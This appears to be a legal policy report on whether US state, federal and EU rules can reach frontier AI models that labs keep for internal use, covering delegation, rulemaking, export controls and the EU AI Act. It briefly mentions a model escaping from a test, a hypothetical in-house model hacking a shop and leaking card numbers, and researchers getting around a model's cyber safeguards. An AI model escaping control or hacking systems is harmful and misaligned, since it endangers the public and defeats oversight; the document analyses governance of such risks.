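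The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving away its power to make law, but in practice the limit is loose. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and boundaries on the agency's authority (Mondaq, *Tax Law Increasingly Subject To Administrative And Constitutional Law*). The Supreme Court has accepted instructions as vague as recovering "excessive profits" from military contractors, and it has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a Harvard Law Review comment, calls the doctrine "remarkably lax". The Court decided the case itself in June 2025, voting 6–3 to uphold a scheme that collects money from telecommunications companies (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund*, 2025).

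The Kill Switch bill would very likely pass this test because it has a clear purpose and lists factors for the Secretary to consider. A challenger could still quote the last factor, which is anything else the Secretary finds relevant. Justice Gorsuch would demand more, since he argued in a 2019 dissent that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and leave only details to agencies. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), he and Roberts both remarked that the FTC has broad power to define unfair practices. The remarks did not decide the case, but a lab's lawyers would certainly cite them.

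### Could DHS cover a lab that offers nothing to outsiders?

Suppose Congress passes the Kill Switch bill as drafted, and DHS uses its first update to drop the requirement that a company make its model available to a third party. That change alone would bring few additional companies under the law, because a covered entity must also earn $500 million from the technology, which is difficult without customers. A trading firm might qualify if its in-house model earned that much from trading, but Rowan, the invented lab, has no sales and would not. To cover Rowan, DHS would also have to replace the revenue requirement, leaving only one of the bill's three original conditions, that the company operates the technology.

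DHS would have some good arguments from the text. In the 13 July draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, the definitions of covered entity and covered technology both begin "Except as otherwise provided in this section". Within the section, only the Secretary's yearly rule changes the definition of covered technology, so the phrase presumably refers to that rule. If the phrase means the same thing in both places, both definitions are defaults that DHS may replace.

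The deadline also supports DHS's position, because the first update is due 90 days after enactment, when computing prices and company revenues would hardly have changed. If "update" meant only keeping the numbers current, DHS would have almost nothing to change in the first one. DHS could also point to the exemption for non-commercial use, which covers an entity that "operates or makes available to a third party" a covered technology. Congress would have had little reason to exempt companies that only operate a model if the statute could never cover them.

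A lab would argue that the power to update a definition does not let an agency discard most of it. In 1994 the Supreme Court considered a law that let the Federal Communications Commission "modify" certain duties of telephone companies. The commission had used this power to excuse every long-distance carrier except the dominant one from filing rates. The Court held that "modify" means to make moderate changes and that the commission had removed a central part of the law. It relied on the same reasoning in 2023 when it rejected student-loan forgiveness. "Update" is arguably milder than "modify" because it suggests keeping pace with events.

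The lab could add that Congress knew how to cover labs without customers, since the FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, bases its coverage on training. It could also invoke the major questions doctrine, because the rule would give DHS some authority over in-house tools at any company with a large enough model. That argument seems weaker. The doctrine is strongest when an agency claims a new power under an old statute, and DHS would be acting within months of an AI law that told it to revise this term. The rule would also affect fewer businesses than the eviction ban did, because few companies have trained a model with $100 million of computing.

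A rule that dropped only the third-party requirement might survive a court challenge, though it would be a close case. A rule that also replaced the revenue requirement would probably fail, because it would leave so little of what Congress wrote. To cover Juniper, which sells one model and hides a stronger one, DHS could more safely leave "covered entity" alone and define "covered technology" to include unreleased versions of a system that the company already sells. That would settle an ambiguity in the bill without removing any of its conditions. Covering Rowan would still require a vote in Congress.

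### New York's limit on agency policymaking

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, set the state's main limit on agency rulemaking in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). The legislature had given the Public Health Council broad power to make public health rules, and lawmakers had repeatedly failed to agree on restricting indoor smoking. The council then adopted its own restrictions. The court struck them down, holding that the grant of power was valid but that the council had used it to make a policy choice that belonged to the legislature.

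The court gave several reasons. The council had weighed health against economic and social interests, for instance by exempting bars and small restaurants. It had written a whole code without legislative guidance, on a subject that lawmakers had tried and failed to settle. The code had also required little special expertise in health. Later courts have treated these as considerations to weigh together, and agencies sometimes win. In 2014 the Court of Appeals struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks, but in 2018 it upheld a city rule requiring flu vaccination for children in certain day-care programmes.

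If New York's office, DIGIT, defined "deploy" to include internal use, a court would probably strike down the rule without reaching *Boreali*, because an agency can't contradict its statute by rule. The statutory definition requires a third party. The safety-framework clause in the New York State Senate's text also lists extensive internal use separately from deployment, which would be redundant if deployment already included it.

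The legislature dealt with internal use through confidential summaries, and replacing that choice with a public report is the kind of policymaking that *Boreali* forbids. The office could cite its power to adopt rules to implement the act, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as broad. It could also argue that it needs the broader definition to serve the act's purpose, since the public transparency report otherwise misses a lab's strongest models. That is a reasonable complaint about the act, but it doesn't entitle the office to override the legislature's choice.

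DIGIT has more freedom with "third party", which the act does not define. It could fill that gap with a rule that treats a sister company as a third party. The same rule could cover outside contractors who use a model for ordinary business.

The office would therefore have to rely on its power to add reporting requirements to learn about purely internal use, assuming the phrase "may consider" grants that power. It could require large developers to notify it when staff start relying on a new frontier model, and to describe the model's uses and safeguards. Such a rule should be fairly defensible under *Boreali*, because the legislature has already decided that the state should receive information about internal use, and the office would only be deciding which facts it needs.

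Requiring labs to publish these notices would be a riskier extension. The office could point to the reporting clause, which also mentions publication. But the act exempts internal-use reports from public-records requests and requires the office to restrict which of its own staff may read them. A court could easily find that the legislature had already decided to keep the reports secret.

The clause also isn't limited to large developers, so the office might try to require notices from Rowan. A challenger would object that the legislature deliberately exempted developers with less revenue from filing internal-use summaries. Requiring a one-page notice would be easier to defend than requiring the full summaries.

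### California's bar on informal rules

California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) would have trouble issuing even a clarifying definition. Section 11340.5 of the state's Government Code forbids agencies to issue or enforce a guideline, manual or other general rule that amounts to a regulation unless they have adopted it through the formal procedure. That procedure normally requires public notice, at least 45 days for comments and review by a separate state office. Lawyers call rules that skip these steps "underground regulations".

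The bar also covers rules that create no new duties, since a rule that merely interprets a statute can count as a regulation if the agency applies it generally. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court refused to give effect to a labour agency's written policy on overtime for maritime workers because the agency had skipped the rulemaking procedure. The ruling did not exempt the employers from the underlying wage orders, which the court then interpreted itself.

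Suppose OES stated in an FAQ about SB 53 that a lab uses a model "extensively" once 100 employees rely on it each week. This would apply to every large developer and make a vague word specific, so it would almost certainly be an underground regulation. The exception for forms and their instructions wouldn't help, because it doesn't allow an agency to create a new duty through a form. Nor would the exception for the only legally tenable reading of a statute, because 100 employees is clearly not the only possible meaning of "extensively". Following the formal procedure would not clearly solve the problem either, because OES has no general rulemaking power under SB 53.

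New York has looser rules on guidance. Its administrative procedure act doesn't require rulemaking for forms and explanatory statements that have no legal effect of their own. DIGIT could therefore publish its reading of "extensively" without a comment period, as long as it didn't treat that reading as binding.

### How long a rule takes

To change a rule, a federal agency must usually publish a proposal, take comments, respond to them and publish a final version. It must then wait at least 30 days, or 60 for some major rules, before the rule takes effect. LawAI's paper estimates that reaching a final rule takes several months to several years. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several more months.

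The Kill Switch bill gives DHS 90 days to make the rules. If the President signed it on 15 January 2027, the rules would be due on 15 April. If DHS took a month to draft a proposal and a month for comments, it would have 30 days to read and answer the comments, obtain White House review and publish the rules. The waiting period before the rules take effect would probably come after that, since the bill doesn't clearly require them to be in force by the deadline.

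An agency may skip some or all of these steps for "good cause", meaning that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The Commerce Department used this exception in October 2023 to waive the usual 30-day wait for controls on advanced AI chips. A short deadline helps an agency claim good cause, but courts have generally not treated one as enough on its own. DHS would have a reasonable case for quickly adopting the bill's existing definitions, but a weaker one for dropping a condition without notice, because the newly covered labs would have had no chance to object. Congress could avoid this dispute by using the bill to waive or shorten the comment period, but the draft doesn't do so.

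A lawsuit can delay a rule further. A federal court may postpone a rule while it hears the case if the challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later victory could not repair. The court also considers the public interest. In January 2022 the Supreme Court suspended a federal rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested, and the government withdrew the rule within two weeks.

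A closed lab would struggle to show serious harm from having to keep a working off switch. It would have a better argument against having to report incidents that involve a secret model, because it can't take back what it tells the government. DHS could answer that the draft exempts nonpublic filings from disclosure.

The bill tells the Secretary to impose the duty to maintain a switch by rule, rather than imposing it directly. If DHS put that duty and an ambitious new definition in the same rule, and a lab persuaded a court to suspend the whole rule, the suspension would free every company from the duty. DHS should therefore put the duty and the definition in separate rules. If the new definition then failed, the one in the bill would still apply, and companies such as OpenAI would still need a switch for the models they sell.

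New York's process is also slow. The Department of Financial Services took 14 months to formally propose rules under a May 2025 law on buy-now-pay-later lending, according to Cooley's *NYDFS Proposes Rules to Enact Buy Now, Pay Later Statute*. The governor signed the RAISE Act's amendments in March 2026, so at the same pace a formal proposal under that act would appear in May 2027, followed by 60 days of comments. The state allows emergency rules without prior comment, but they expire after 90 days unless the agency renews them. In the meantime, DIGIT would have to rely on the act's definitions and any guidance it had published.

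### What to fix in the statute and what to delegate

LawAI's paper describes a trade-off between defining a term in the statute and leaving the definition to an agency. A statutory definition has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court, but only the legislature can change it. An agency can change its own definition more easily and draw on technical expertise, but it faces the legal risks above. A narrow delegation may not let the agency respond to a new kind of system, while a very broad one gives unelected officials more discretion and makes a constitutional challenge more likely.

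A legislature can fix part of a definition and let an agency set the rest. The final version of California's SB 1047 set a threshold of 10^26 operations until 2027 and let a state agency choose the figure after that. If the agency missed the date, the old threshold would have stayed in force. To be covered, a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could not change that amount. As computing became cheaper, a growing range of powerful models could have fallen outside the law. SB 53 delegates less. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts SB 53's annual reassessment with the European Commission's power to amend the EU's thresholds itself.

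An agency may need the power to replace what a threshold measures as well as to change its number. In the 1990s the US government controlled supercomputer exports according to how many operations per second the machines could theoretically perform. Officials raised the threshold repeatedly as ordinary computers got faster. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were, in the paper's words, "ineffective at best". An AI law could have the same problem if an agency could adjust a compute threshold but not replace it with a test of what models can do.

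For closed labs, this is a reason to delegate the technical measures to an agency but settle in the statute whether the law covers internal use. A compute threshold goes out of date quickly as chips improve, but whether a law should cover a model that only its developer's staff use is a policy choice that doesn't depend on hardware. An agency that makes that choice alone will have to defend it in court. The legislature could define a covered company to include one that operates a model for its own purposes, "as defined by regulation". The agency could then decide when a trial becomes regular use and whether contractors count as staff, with much less risk of losing a lawsuit.

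Stating in the statute whether it covers labs without customers also protects that decision from a later change of administration. If one Secretary could add these labs through the yearly update, a later Secretary could probably remove them the same way. A company planning a two-year training run would not know which rule would apply when it finished.

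## Existing federal powers applied to closed labs in 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands. The department acted by letter, with no comment period and no definition of a frontier model. The same month, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary review of new models before release. By October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress wrote none of the underlying statutes for AI, so their triggers differ from those in the state laws. For an internal-only model, the important trigger is the nationality of the staff.

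### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays former White House AI czar David Sacks's account that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access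 to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, The Straits Times reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

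Sacks said the flaw made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic disagreed, saying the flaw had exposed a few minor software vulnerabilities that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Read literally, the two letters let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5.

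Lutnick lifted all the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

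### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, with which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control office, can privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Lutnick's letter was new in that it covered every foreign national in the world.

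Lutnick cited two powers. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second power fits the order badly, because under the order a Canadian accountant using Fable in Toronto also needed a licence.

A more basic problem is whether a customer who types a question into a hosted model receives an export at all. Under export law's "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign national is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user receives no such release, because the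 user sees only answers and never the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology.

According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, BIS also concluded in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and all three opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely pointless if existing law already covered it.

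Commerce could reply that access gives away more than it seems to, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to reverse engineering ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code a release, distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answers one.

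Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory that avoids the difficulty. Export law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. That definition might cover an answer containing working attack code, which plainly reaches the user. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not any kind of answer, and Anthropic could have complied with a control on dangerous answers by filtering them.

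The argument against treating hosted access as an export therefore looks strong, especially since *Loper Bright*. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may have little left to decide.

### Why private weights are easier to control than published ones

The legal doubts mostly concern users, who never receive the weights. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, because they are the technology itself. A lab that copies its weights to a server in London has exported them in the ordinary sense. Letting a foreign engineer in San Francisco download them is probably a deemed export.

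The export regulations largely do not reach published weights. The Harvard essay explains that they exempt software that is already widely disseminated, in line with First Amendment values of free access to information. Once Alder, the invented company that publishes its models, has posted a set of weights, the exemption would very likely apply. A letter from Commerce would also achieve little, because the weights would already be public. Commerce might try to act just before publication, but an order not to publish would invite a free-speech challenge.

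The same essay suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exemption for Fable 5. That is less obvious, because Anthropic had widely distributed access to the model, not the model itself. Still, the argument is awkward for Commerce. If access counts as releasing the model, Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the general public. If it doesn't, foreign customers had received nothing that the deemed-export rule covers. The exemption is harder to claim for more closed models. Mythos 5 had too few users for Anthropic to make this argument, and a lab with an internal-only model couldn't make it at all.

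Labs have no standing rule for determining whether their weights need a licence. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put some weights on the control list, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Until Commerce writes another, BIS has to send letters naming each model it wants to control. According to Mondaq, BIS could instead publish a temporary control with technical parameters, so that every developer could see what concerned the government.

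### Foreign employees and an internal-only model

Rowan, the hypothetical lab with no revenue and one in-house model, has few duties under the state AI laws, but export law could affect it much more. Suppose it has 300 employees, 90 of them foreign nationals. Twenty of the 90 work on training and can copy the weights. The other 70 only use the model through an internal chat window.

Under a letter worded like Anthropic's, Rowan would need licences for all 90. If a court decided that merely using a model is not a release, Rowan would need them only for the 20. The second reading seems better, because an employee at a chat window learns no more about the weights than a customer would. On either reading, it doesn't matter that Rowan has no customers or sales, or whether it has "deployed" anything.

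Under the employee part of Lutnick's order, some Anthropic employees still couldn't use the company's most advanced models in late June, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, at least for Mythos, two weeks into the episode.

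The power has two large gaps. Export law restricts who receives a technology, not what the technology does. A licence requirement for foreigners would not stop Rowan's other 210 employees from running the model continuously with no monitoring. BIS also has to know that a model exists before it can write a letter about it. In June the warning came from researchers at another company who had tested a product, but nobody outside Rowan can test Rowan's model.

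### The June order and the August framework

Ten days before Lutnick's first letter, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model qualified, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

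The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials, and bases the decision on a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities. A lab can work out whether the state laws apply by counting its own computing operations, but it can't check its models against a secret test, so it has to ask whether they are covered.

Officials showed the framework to selected companies on 4 August. People familiar with the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. The executive order does not mention the closed-source condition and refers simply to "AI models". The officials who wrote the framework therefore narrowed the order's scope. The White House had still not published the framework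 by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The exclusion covers open models generally, so it exempts both US and Chinese open-weight developers. Fortune (2026) observed that this seems to leave out the models Washington worries about most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A voluntary American programme was never likely to attract those companies, but the exclusion is harder to justify for American developers. Publishing weights is irreversible, so a review beforehand would arguably be worth more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Fortune also reports that some open-source supporters worry the exclusion will lead customers to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

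### What "voluntary" has meant

In late June, before the framework existed, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would approve access customer by customer during the preview. OpenAI agreed to the request, though Altman said publicly that the process wasn't optimal.

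No law required OpenAI to agree. But if Sacks's account is right, Anthropic had refused a similar request about two weeks earlier and then received a binding order. There is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI with the same treatment, though Anthropic's example may have made a threat unnecessary. Anthropic's cooperation on future models is now voluntary only in a limited sense, since Lutnick can restore the controls if he decides the company has not kept its word.

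### A model with no release date

The 30-day review is timed to a planned release, so it never starts for the stronger model that Juniper, the invented lab, keeps for its own engineers. Juniper could still volunteer, because the order lets developers ask about models under development. But officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

The framework may even discourage labs from volunteering models for review. During a review, the company must reportedly keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. These precautions would be sensible for a dangerous in-house model, but they apply only if the lab submits it. Juniper's engineers could therefore lose up to a month's use of their best tool by asking for a review, and they can avoid that loss by not asking.

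A later agreement comes closer to covering such models. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page White House accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they promised internal controls on their models during both training and deployment, a team to check those controls, outside auditors, and oversight by an independent board committee. The controls during training would apply to Juniper's hidden model before anyone decided whether to release it. Whether "deployment" includes everyday use by staff will probably depend on the standards each company writes for itself.

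The signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A lab that didn't sign, such as Rowan, has made none of these commitments.

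### Consumer protection and computer crime

The FTC's investigation rests on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) reported in October that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits.

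Both tests depend on consumers, so they fit hosted models best. The FTC could still examine an internal-only model in some cases. If Juniper told customers that it closely supervised all its AI systems while its in-house model ran unmonitored, the statement might be deceptive. If that model broke into a shop's computers and leaked shoppers' card numbers, the FTC might call Juniper's lax security unfair, even though the shoppers had never heard of Juniper. But a lab with no customers makes few promises to consumers, and the FTC has little basis for acting against a dangerous model that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

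Criminal law also applies whether or not a model has been released. In his June order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But the main hacking offences generally require intent, so they apply more readily to a criminal who directs a model to hack than to a lab whose model escapes from a test.

### Speed and its costs

The best argument for using existing powers is that they were available immediately. Lutnick's letter took both models offline within hours, without a new law or rulemaking. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents stopping the transfer first and settling the technical dispute afterwards as the cautious course. If officials believed that a flaw gave foreign attackers a serious weapon, it would have been unreasonable to wait for a comment period.

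In response, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. If older and weaker models could do the same things, as Anthropic found, the gain was probably modest.

Some of the criticism applies less to closed labs than to open ones. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. That is a serious problem for published weights, but a closed lab's servers are a chokepoint, and Anthropic had shut off access by midnight.

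A better objection is that Lutnick set no threshold for how capable a model or how serious a flaw had to be. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that his standard would essentially halt new releases if applied to everyone, because no developer can make a model immune to such tricks. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, so some observers suspected that officials had singled it out. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Officials had good reason not to publish details of a working attack, but that doesn't explain why they shared so few with Anthropic.

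Because the August framework is secret, smaller companies have to guess what the government expects, while competitors that attended the meetings roughly know. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in a statute. In its June statement, the company asked for a power over unsafe "deployments". If Congress used that word and defined it as California and New York do, the process would not cover a model that a lab kept for its own staff.

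## The European Union, South Korea and China

The European Union's AI Act already gives a regulator power to investigate, restrict and fine the developers of the most powerful models. Its drafters started from product-safety law, which covers what companies supply to others, so its duties for general-purpose models depend on whether a model has reached the market. This works for hosted or published models but leaves room for dispute over whether the duties cover models used only inside the company. South Korea and China also tie their duties to providing AI to others. South Korea's government set the key threshold by decree, and China's regulators wrote the scope of their rules themselves.

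### Models on the market and systems in use

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers providers, wherever they are based, who place an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, or put an AI system into service there. A model is essentially a set of weights, while a system is a usable tool built around a model, such as a chatbot or a coding agent. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

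The Act defines the verbs as follows:

- To make a model or system available on the market is to supply it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free.
- To place it on the market is to make it available there for the first time.
- To put a system into service is to supply it for first use to a deployer, or "for own use in the Union".

A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority. That can include the developer, whereas "deploy" in the California and New York laws requires a third party.

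The Act's wording on own use applies only to systems. Suppose Cedar, the invented grocery company, builds a hiring tool on its in-house model and uses it at an office in Dublin. Cedar has put a system into service, but Article 2 has no provision for putting a model into service, so the model inside the tool would seem to fall outside the Act. This matters because the duties aimed at catastrophic risk apply to models. The Act's most demanding duties for systems apply to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, which do not include ordinary coding agents.

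The Act places its heaviest model duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes this risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. CSIS notes that the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before training ends. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

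Several exclusions protect research. The Act doesn't apply to a model or system if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone "specifically developed" it and put it into service. It also doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model or system is marketed or put into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are marketed.

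### Recital 97 gives, takes away and gives back

EU laws open with numbered recitals, which explain the articles that follow. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act deals with in-house models in four consecutive sentences that support different conclusions.

The recital first says that when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Combined with the definition that includes own use, this would cover nearly every in-house model, because staff normally use a model through a chat window or coding tool. The next sentence exempts a model used for "purely internal processes" if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect anyone's rights. The recital then says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". It ends by repeating that the definition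 excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they are placed on the market.

Suppose Juniper and Rowan, the invented labs from the state-law comparison, open offices in Dublin, where engineers use their in-house models every day. Juniper's hidden model writes most of the code behind the product Juniper sells. This coding is arguably essential to a service for others, so Juniper can't easily claim the exception for internal processes.

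Rowan's use looks purely internal because it sells nothing, but it trained its model with more than 10^26 operations, well above the systemic-risk threshold, so its position depends on the word "always". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, interprets that sentence to mean that a model with systemic risk cannot use the exception. On that interpretation, the Act covers Rowan's model. Rowan would reply that an obligation is "relevant" only once a model is on the market, and that its model is still a research tool.

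### Does the Act cover an internal-only model?

Lawyers have not settled the question. In *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026), Christoph Winter, who edits the commentary, says that many of the EU AI Act's most consequential provisions on general-purpose models have more than one reasonable interpretation.

In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in detail that the Act covers internal deployment. One of his arguments is that a lab places a model on the market when it gives the model to its own staff, because it is supplying the model for use in a commercial setting. He cites an EU deforestation regulation that defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business. Pistillo admits that this reading strains the ordinary meaning of "placing on the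 market". It would also leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

Pistillo thinks the first sentence of recital 97 is a better basis. A bare set of weights can't do much, so a lab that wants useful work from a model gives it tools, permissions and an interface. The lab has then built a system, and when staff begin using it in the EU, the model counts as marketed under the recital. Under the opposite reading, he adds, the Act would oddly cover an in-house system built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on the world's most capable general-purpose model.

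The narrow reading starts from the text of Article 2, which mentions putting systems into service but, in the same sentence, does not mention putting models into service. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* starts from roughly this position, saying that the Act in essence applies only to models placed on the EU market, though it acknowledges arguments for a wider reach. It also concludes that the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face could not have triggered a reporting duty by itself.

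Pistillo's better argument is weakened by its dependence on recital 97. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret articles but doesn't let a recital override one. Pistillo relies on this rule to dismiss another recital that would widen the research exemption, and a lab could use the same rule against recital 97. The best reply is that "placing on the market" is vague enough for the recital to explain it without contradicting it. For a model with systemic risk that European staff use for everyday work, the wider reading seems somewhat stronger, since the narrow one gives the first and third sentences of the recital much less effect. But a lab could still reasonably take the narrow view.

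Even on the wider reading, a lab could invoke the research exemption. Pistillo reads it narrowly because of the words "specifically" and "sole", and because another recital treats product-oriented research separately. He distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research by borrowing from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which describes scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the result, but not a model that looks for ways to use the lab's chips more efficiently. Rowan's model would fall outside the exemption because it helps build a successor that Rowan may sell.

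The comparison with chemicals has limits. Pistillo points out that the Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on a very large scale, and that the EU's data-protection law describes research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. If a court preferred that description, Rowan would have a much stronger case.

A lab could also keep its in-house model out of Europe. If everyone who uses Rowan's model works in California, Rowan isn't putting a system into service "in the Union". But Article 2 also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, so the Act could apply to the system if Rowan sends the model's results to a Dublin office. Whether the Act would then apply to the model is less clear, because that clause mentions only systems.

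### What the Commission's guidelines add

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list examples of placing a model on the market. Most are ways of reaching customers, such as an online interface, a download or a copy installed on a customer's own machines. The last is a model used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Recital 97 leaves such models out of an exception, while the guidelines directly count them as placed on the market. This helps the Commission apply the law to Juniper, whose hidden model supports a product.

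The 2025 guidelines are less helpful with Rowan because their list doesn't repeat the statement, in the Commission's 2024 answers, that a model with systemic risk can never use the exception. If the Commission pursued Rowan, it would presumably cite those answers, and Rowan would cite the guidelines.

Another passage could matter more to labs that sell one model and hide another. The Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training on a huge body of data. Anything the same company later develops from that run counts as the same model, whether before or after the model goes on sale. So if Juniper's hidden model is a further-trained version of its hosted one, Juniper has already placed it on the market, and the duty to keep assessing risks applies to both versions. The same applies to a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards.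 If the hidden model came from a new pre-training run, it is a separate model, and Juniper would again have to argue about recital 97.

A lab can also use a large in-house model to train a smaller one that it sells, a form of distillation. The smaller model's total must include the computing used to generate private training data, but the lab need not count the operations that trained the large model. The smaller model could therefore stay below 10^25 operations even if the large one was far above. The example about internal processes might still cover the large model, since the lab could hardly have made the smaller one without it. The guidelines don't address this case, and a lab could argue that the large model helped to develop the product but isn't needed to run it.

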